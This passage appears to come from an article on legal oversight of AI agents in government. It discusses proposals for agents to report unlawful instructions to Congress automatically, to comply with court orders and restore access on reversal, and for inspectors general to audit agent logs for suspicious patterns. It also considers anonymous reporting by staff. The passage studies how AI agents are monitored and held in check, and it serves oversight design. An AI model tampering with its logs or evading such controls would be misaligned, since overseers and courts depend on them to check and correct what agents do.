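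O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter suggest that agents could also report suspected abuses to Congress automatically. That would replace some of what whistleblowers do, but false alarms could overwhelm the people reading the reports. Suppose agents receive 10 million instructions a month, 100 of them unlawful. If they correctly report 90 of those and wrongly report one in every thousand of the rest, Congress will get about 10,090 reports, fewer than 1% of them about real abuses. Congress would need its own AI tools to sort the reports, as well as staff with security clearances.

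The same researchers ask whether agents could obey court orders automatically. If a judge ordered the government to stop using the senator's tax records, every agent could lose access to them within minutes, even if officials wanted to ignore the ruling. The system would also have to restore access if a higher court reversed the order. Judges would need a reliable way to check what the agents had done, since the officials who broke the law might also control the logs.

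Inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside agencies, could use AI to search those logs for suspicious patterns, such as ten agents collecting different records on the same senator. That could catch an order that no single agent had reason to refuse. But inspectors also need protection from the people they investigate. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once.

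Some people would probably still work for the government even if AI did most of its tasks, and they might see things that the agents had not reported. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter suggest AI tools that would let these people contact inspectors general or Congress anonymously. But if only three people knew about an operation, their boss could probably guess which of them had sent a message, even without a name on it.
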